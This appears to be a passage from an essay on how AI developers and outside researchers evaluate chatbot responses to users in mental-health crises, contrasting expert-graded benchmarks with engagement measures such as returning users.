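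Developers have gone furthest with expert audits, mostly in mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The company then built a public test with more than 80 licensed experts, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Unlike most earlier tests, it covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship, as well as emergencies. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes results from that test, along with conversations with simulated users in distress, tests for users under 18, and performance in cases that users had flagged.

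Outsiders have begun to check this work. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of leading models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled when it was less clear, for example when a user asked for a story or roleplay about suicide.

All these tests grade what the assistant writes. They can show that a response meets an expert's standard, which is better than asking whether the user liked it, but Cabot's counsellors would probably have met the professional standards of 1940 too. After launch, companies track a different measure most closely. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI still treated returning users as a key sign of success after the crises that the New York Times described. The Mexican therapy app would have scored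 badly on that measure, because its benefits continued after people stopped using it.
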